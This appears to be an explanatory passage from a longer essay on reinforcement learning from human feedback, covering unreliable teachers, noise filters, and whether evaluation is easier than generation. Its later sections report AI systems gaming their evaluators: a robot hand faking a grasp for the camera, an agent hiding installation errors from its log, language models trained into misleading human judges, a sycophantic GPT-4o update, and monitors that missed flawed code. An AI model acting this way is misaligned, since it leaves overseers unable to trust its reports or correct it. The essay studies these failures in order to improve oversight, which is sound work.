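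The system's confidence in this verdict is the difference between 73 and 27 per cent, or about 0.45. The system adds this amount to the evidence for Dana and to the evidence against Eli and Fay. When the dog takes the same step from the same tile again, the system recalculates the verdict from the stored answers and the latest trust scores. If nothing else has changed those scores, the step now has about a 76 per cent probability of being good, and the confidence is about 0.53. The system asks the teachers again with a probability of one minus that confidence, or about 47 per cent, and adds any new answers to the old ones.

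The system has no correct answers to check the teachers' verdicts against. It raises its trust in teachers when they agree with verdicts that themselves depend on that trust, so Guo and colleagues have to assume that more than half of the teachers do better than chance. If most do worse, the system will tend to raise its trust in them when they err and lose trust in the few who are right.

In the first trial, 50 simulated teachers each answered a random tenth of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, which gave about five answers per question. The combined method was nearly always more accurate than multiplication or voting alone. Voting did slightly better when all the teachers were equally reliable and right less than 75 per cent of the time, since there were then no differences in reliability for the trust scores to measure.

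In the second trial, five simulated teachers guided a learner through a grid of 100 cells with cliffs. When the teachers were right between 55 and 90 per cent of the time on average, asking again about doubtful steps led to better policies than either asking once about each step or asking every time, which took around ten times as many questions. With teachers who were right 70 per cent of the time, the learner came about 90 per cent of the way to the best policy, compared with about 70 per cent for a learner with a single teacher.

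Unlike the owner who misremembered the routine, these simulated teachers made independent errors, and could correct an error just by answering again.

*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extends Advise to several teachers. It estimates how often each teacher is right by comparing the teacher's marks with what the learner has discovered from a game's score. A teacher who is right 20 per cent of the time is then as useful as one who is right 80 per cent of the time, because the learner can reverse the marks. In a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated teachers, the estimates converged to the true values. When the program instead wrongly assumed that a single teacher was right 80 per cent of the time, it learned much less well.

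Reversing a teacher's answers is riskier without a score. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the difference in predicted reward between two segments by a trust value for each teacher, then applies the Bradley–Terry formula. The program follows a teacher's answers if this value is positive, ignores them if it is zero, and reverses them if it is negative. The teachers don't need to judge the same pairs of segments.

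However, reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the answers alone can't show whether Dana is right and Eli perverse, or the other way round. The program starts by weighting every teacher equally, so the majority usually determines the sign of the learned reward. When most teachers were reliable, the sign was correct in about 99 per cent of small simulated tests. With a perverse majority, the program could learn to do the opposite of what the reliable teachers wanted.

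### Errors in the difficult cases

RIME's designers tested it mainly on random flips, but people are more likely to err when a question is hard. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested errors that depend on what the clips contain. They made 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of a simulated teacher's answers wrong in tasks with walking robots, a running robot and robot arms. They either chose the wrong answers at random or concentrated them on pairs of similar clips, pairs in which one robot used much more force than the other, pairs that the reward model scored almost equally, or combinations of these.

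Errors on close pairs are hard for RIME to detect. Suppose the reward model gives the better clip a 55 per cent chance of being preferred. The right answer has a surprise of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.80, both far below a limit of 1.7, so RIME would keep either. These errors can also accumulate, because they always occur on the questions where correct answers would help the model most.

Other errors did less harm than random flips. When the teacher confused clips that looked much alike, their rewards were usually similar too, so a wrong choice did little harm. With 40 per cent of answers wrong, a walking robot trained with RIME had an average return of 360 when the errors fell on similar clips and 120 when they were random. Errors linked to large forces were often easier to filter out because they formed a clear pattern.

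Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other methods that have no filter. They report that RIME was not consistently the best of the four in 94 per cent of cases with the running robot, 63 per cent with the two-legged walker and 56 per cent with the four-legged one. In the worst case, 40 per cent of the teacher's answers about the running robot were wrong, and the errors fell on pairs that were both similar and close. RIME's average return was then 0.04, compared with 280 for PEBBLE, so the filter had prevented any learning.

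RIME does better when the methods are compared by average final return. Each robot was tested with 32 combinations of error type and error rate. RIME had the highest average return in 6 of these with the running robot, 16 with the two-legged walker and 23 with the four-legged one. If the four methods were equally good, each would come first in about 8. With the four-legged robot, RIME came first for every type of error when 10 per cent of answers were wrong. However, each average comes from only five runs, and the results vary widely between runs. The study shows that a filter can do serious harm when its assumption fails, but it does not show that designers should avoid filters altogether.

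A designer who knows what confuses the teacher can use a simpler remedy. In a further test with errors on similar clips, the researchers gave the program the type of error and its rate. The program discarded the most similar pairs, in proportion to the error rate, and did better than RIME at every rate. Without the rate, keeping only the half of the pairs whose answers were least likely to be wrong still helped when 30 or 40 per cent of answers were wrong.

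### Machines as teachers

Language models can answer comparison questions in place of people, but they also make errors. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes large collections of answers from crowdworkers, language models or both, in which some answers contradict others. Its method trains several reward models to represent the different patterns in the answers. This can help whether the contradictions come from errors or from conflicting aims, but the patterns don't show which is the cause.

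Li and colleagues asked three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, a model that can interpret images, which of two pictures was closer to a goal. In one task, where a cart had to keep a pole upright, the smallest model was wrong 45.8 per cent of the time, the middle one 7.0 per cent and the largest 0.8 per cent. In the other, where a robot arm had to move a football into a goal, the error rates were 46.3, 35.6 and 29.6 per cent.

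The smallest model's answers in the pole task were barely more accurate than chance overall, yet the learner's average return was −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors occurred at random. Most of the model's errors were on pictures in which the pole stood at nearly the same angle. The model could still tell an upright pole from a fallen one, which was enough for the learner to learn from. An error rate can therefore mislead a designer who doesn't know which questions the teacher got wrong.

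No learner solved the football task with any of the three models as teacher. Besides confusing similar pictures, the models sometimes overlooked a ball that the goal partly hid. In one picture, the ball was already in the goal, but the model said it was out of view. Larger models gave more correct answers but didn't always produce better learners, although the researchers ran the larger ones only once each. Current models are much stronger, so the exact error rates are out of date. But a stronger model can still make most of its errors on one kind of picture, and you couldn't tell that from a low overall error rate.

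### When the teachers are people

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated teachers or from errors that researchers added. Cheng and colleagues also ran a trial in which five students with no background in robotics gave 100 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of their answers contradicted a reward that experts had written for the task. The robot still learned to do several backflips in a row with RIME, which performed significantly better than PEBBLE.

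The students' errors were probably not random. If 40 per cent of the answers had been flipped at random, each answer would have carried at most 0.03 bits of information, and all 100 together about 3 bits. Three bits can distinguish only eight possibilities, which seems too few for learning a backflip. The students may have disagreed with the experts mainly when the two options hardly differed, or cared about something that the experts' formula left out.

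*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports an even larger mismatch in two tasks with a simulated robot hand. People's preferences contradicted the official reward 60 per cent of the time in one task and 55 per cent in the other, more often than random answers would. The paper treats these contradictions as noise and shows that several methods fail when about half the answers in a simulated task are randomly flipped.

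Random errors alone would not push disagreement above 50 per cent. People may have consistently misread the movements, or judged them by a different standard from the official reward, like the volunteers who preferred graceful robots to high-scoring ones. Reversing their answers would help if they misread the movements, but if they used a different standard, it would train the robot to do what they disliked.

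## Judging what one could not do oneself

A learner that improves by winning approval could end up more skilled than the person who approves. Someone who can't do a backflip can train a robot to do one, and the same might be true of software or research that no teacher could produce alone. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Recognising good behaviour is easier than producing it.
2. The learner will sometimes produce behaviour worth approving.
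3. The teacher's approval tracks real quality, even after the learner has trained to win it.

If all these conditions hold, the learner searches and the teacher only has to choose, so the result can be better than anything the teacher could have demonstrated.

### Why judging might be easier

The robot's backflip is a good example. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot learned it from about 900 judgements while practising for the equivalent of 70 hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the same movement by hand, and the robot they trained on it flipped less elegantly.

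In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned such cases into a general assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A teacher who instead marks each action by its value or advantage, as TAMER and COACH expect, has to know roughly how to do the task well. Leike and colleagues point out that a learner taught this way will seldom greatly surpass people. A teacher who judges only the outcome leaves the learner to work out which actions led to it.

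They draw an analogy with computer science. Suppose a traveller wants a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. Nobody knows a method that finds one quickly on every map, but anyone can check a proposed trip by ticking off the towns. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are similarly hard to solve but easy to check. However, computer scientists define this class of problems by how easy the solutions are to check, so the analogy gives little indication of how many real tasks belong to it.

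Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives everyday examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but little time to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any visitor can quickly tell whether it works. Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely matches quality, and the checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. A person who watches clips one at a time only partly meets these conditions.

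### Flaws that are as hard to find as to avoid

Wei also lists tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that anyone could invent in a minute would take years to test. Leike and colleagues add yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as giving one. They propose asking the learner for an explanation as well, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

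Even in the Instagram example, whether visitors can judge the site depends on what they are checking. They can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. To judge that, they would first need to know to ask about it, and people who can't do a task often don't know what to ask.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces a wide disagreement about AI to whether checking solutions is generally easy. If it is, people can delegate work they couldn't do themselves, but otherwise they may accept bad work without ever finding out.

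Some objects are easier to make than to check. Anyone with a computer can pick two large prime numbers and multiply them, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to tell that it has exactly two prime factors. The check becomes easy if whoever made the number also supplies the two primes. A teacher can likewise refuse any work that comes without evidence they can follow. This policy works well against honest confusion, but it gives the learner a reason to produce evidence that looks easy to follow, whether or not it is sound.

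Secure software is a harder case because a single flaw can let an attacker in. A careful programmer can stick to simple designs, while a reviewer has to rule out mistakes throughout someone else's code. Defenders of the premise rightly reply that confirming a flaw somebody has pointed out is usually much easier than finding it, but confirming and fixing one flaw after another never establishes that none are left. A reviewer who catches nine flaws in ten is very useful if each flaw does a little damage, but not if any one of them would be a disaster.

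Everyday experience may also make checking look easier than it is. People tend to delegate work they can check, and they don't remember the flaws they never noticed. Cases where the truth comes out later are a fairer test. If an attacker breaks into a program, for example, researchers can ask how many reviewers had approved it and how long they had spent checking it.

### Attempts worth approving

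The teacher doesn't have to wait for a good attempt if one bad attempt is visibly better than another, as with the backflip. Wei's example is fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. A program can measure any arrangement, so it can detect even a tiny improvement. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and tests them, made several mathematical discoveries on problems like this.

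The premise fails if every attempt looks equally bad, as with the ten-move routine that earned praise only when it was perfect. It can also fail if the attempts are too dangerous. Leike and colleagues mention a cooking robot that might use poisonous ingredients and must learn to avoid them without serving them first.

Sometimes the learner lacks the information it needs to succeed. Some of its failed attempts may still look better than others, so the teacher approves the most convincing one.

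### Clean paws

Suppose the owner can't see the yard and judges each walk by the dog's paws at the door. An untrained dog takes 100 walks, 50 along the path and 50 through the garden. Its paws are clean after all the path walks and after two of the garden walks, when it happened to stop on the doormat. Since 50 of the 52 walks that ended with clean paws, or 96 per cent, were along the path, the owner decides to praise the dog when its paws are clean.

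With γ = 0.9, praise worth 1 after the six steps of the path has a value of 0.59 at the start. The dog can get the same praise in three steps, two through the garden and one to wipe its feet, for a value of 0.81. It therefore learns to cross the garden and use the mat, so its paws are always clean even though it never keeps to the path. The 96 per cent reliability of the owner's test applied only to a dog that had not been trained to pass it.

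OpenAI describes a similar problem in the research that produced the backflip. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Some of its attempts happened to end with the hand in that position, people approved of them, and training made such attempts more common, so the robot didn't need any intention to deceive. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

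The robot hand differs from a learner that exploits only the reward model. Leike and colleagues show an Atari learner that trained against a reward model after people had stopped correcting the model. Its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed. Christiano and colleagues found that new comparisons can correct such a learner, because people can see that its behaviour is bad. More comparisons of the robot hand from the same camera would only have brought more approval.

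### A log with the errors missing

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when a teacher sees only part of what the learner does. In their main example, an AI system installs a driver and then a package that needs it, and the teacher reads only the log. When the system tries to install the package, it can let any error message appear in the log or add a command that hides it.

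The driver is worth 1. If the second installation succeeds, it adds 10, and if it fails, it subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts another 1 for the teacher. With a 50 per cent chance of success, an open attempt has an expected value of $1 + 0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 5 = 3.5$. With the errors hidden, it is $1 + 0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 6 = 3$.

After a hidden failure, the log mentions only the driver. Suppose the teacher thinks it equally likely that the system stopped there, which is worth 1, or that it hid a failure, which is worth −5. The log then looks worth −2 on average, which is better than the −4 of an open failure. Successes look the same either way, so the three plans compare as follows:

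| Plan | True value | Value to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Install openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |

A learner that maximises approval will hide its errors unless the teacher suspects a hidden failure more than five times out of six. Once the learner always hides errors, a log that shows only the driver always means a failure, so the teacher should always suspect one. Lang and colleagues note that a perfectly rational teacher who knew the learner's policy would value it correctly, but such a teacher is unrealistic.

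More suspicion can also do harm. If the installation has only a 10 per cent chance of success, the best plan is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1. But a teacher who is 90 per cent sure that a short log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. The same teacher values an open attempt at its true worth of −2.5, so the learner makes the attempt even though stopping would be better. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, which means accepting a real loss to avoid looking worse than one is. They call the opposite fault, looking better than one is to win approval, *deceptive inflation*.

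They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the plan chosen by approval isn't truly the best, provided that the same events always produce the same log. The chosen plan looks at least as good as the best one but is worth less, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger than the best plan's. This can happen only if the teacher overestimates the learner more or underestimates it less.

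A program that knows exactly what the teacher believes can correct for some of this. In three of four simulated cases, such a program found the best policy when the standard method did not, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. The exception was the case in the table, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system was ready to hide an error, so the program can't learn from the teacher's answers which is better. With real people, the program would also have to find out what each person believes.

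### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people to test approval after training. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

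For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and one on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to 250 questions, with three minutes per question and access to the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged solutions to 250 programming problems, with ten minutes per program and the option to run it. Neither group knew whether the model had had this training. Their approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for the trained model's outputs, but those outputs were hardly more often correct.

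| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators were still trying, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. One of these programs passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Asking for an explanation, as Leike and colleagues had suggested, therefore didn't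 protect these evaluators from being misled.

But the study has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models for the questions were never given the passage, so they couldn't reward answers for being correct. The code also cut the passages so short that, by a language model's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. In a rerun with the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

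Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward. They gave both the learner and the reward model the full passage, used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed at around 50 in the original set-up. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the learner improved little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the learner couldn't improve, and one of the other changes seems to have prevented the decline.

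The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with people. The programming task had milder faults, such as problem descriptions cut short in about a third of cases. A strict length limit may also have encouraged dense code that was hard to read.

These findings greatly weaken the evidence that ordinary training makes language models misleading. But the faulty set-up resembles one in which the teacher can't check the answer and the learner can't find it. The main thing the model could still improve was its persuasiveness. Unlike the reward models, the evaluators could look at the passage, yet they still approved more of the wrong answers. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

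### A flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

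Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But a small group of users liked it in a trial, and OpenAI trusted the trial. The trial measured users' approval, including their thumbs-up marks, so it was likely to miss the same faults that the reward missed. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and later promised to add one.

Several parts of the training changed at once, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it is still good evidence that approval can mislead a developer even when millions of people can give it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has caused such problems in practice, but distinguish it from training on paid raters' judgements. A rater can follow instructions to check the facts, while a user may just be enjoying the conversation.

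### Helping the teacher to judge

The white lines around the robot hand show that a little extra information can be enough, but the researchers had already noticed the trick and knew what their judges were missing. Reporting more information also takes time. Lang and colleagues compare a learner that reports too much to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next. They mention one compromise, which is to combine a few laborious judgements of everything the learner did with many easier ones of the visible part.

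Another option is to wait and judge the results. After an update made GPT‑4o flatter users, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to their long-term satisfaction. This should help when bad advice soon causes trouble, but a user who never discovers that the advice was wrong may stay satisfied. Late judgements also slow learning and make credit assignment harder. For some decisions, such as releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, the results may become clear only when it is too late to undo them.

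Wei suggests preparing the check in advance. With an answer key or a thorough set of tests, anyone can judge a solution in seconds. But somebody has to be able to write the key, and the tests need to cover what matters. In Wen and colleagues' study, the programs came to pass simple tests while failing others.

Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modelling* for tasks too large to judge whole. People first train AI assistants on narrow jobs they can judge unaided, then use those assistants to help judge a harder job. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, for example, a teacher could have assistants summarise the plot, follow each character's development and check the grammar. The teacher would still decide whether the novel was good, but would not have to read every page.

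Judging a job part by part works only if the parts cover everything that matters, because the learner can neglect whatever nobody checks. Mistakes can also build up. If a job has ten parts and the teacher has an independent 95 per cent chance of judging each one correctly, all ten judgements will be right only about 60 per cent of the time. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors would grow from one generation of assistants to the next or whether assistants could catch each other's mistakes.

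An assistant can also criticise the work directly. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a large program with subtle bugs. People are bad at finding them, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can more easily decide whether it is real. This uses the first premise again, on a smaller task. In Leike and colleagues' logical notation, the teacher wants

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x,y),$$

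which means that there is some piece of work $x$ that survives every objection $y$. The learner proposes $x$, the assistant looks for the strongest $y$, and the teacher only has to judge that objection. If the assistant misses the real flaw, or shares the learner's blind spot, its silence will make the teacher more confident in bad work.

There is some evidence that help improves judgement, including results with the *FARPLS* interface and with the explanations from Merker and colleagues' robot. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive language models led judges to more truthful answers. These judges hadn't read the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges had several other sources of information, unlike the reward models in the later study.

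None of this settles whether assistance still works once a learner has trained to win the assisted judge's approval. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had not tested most kinds of assistance on subtle, misleading errors. They tried one automatic aid, a detector that uses a model's internal activity to spot flawed programs. A similar detector had been almost perfect on programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed ones. Theirs did little better than chance on programs from a model that had learned to pass people's tests.
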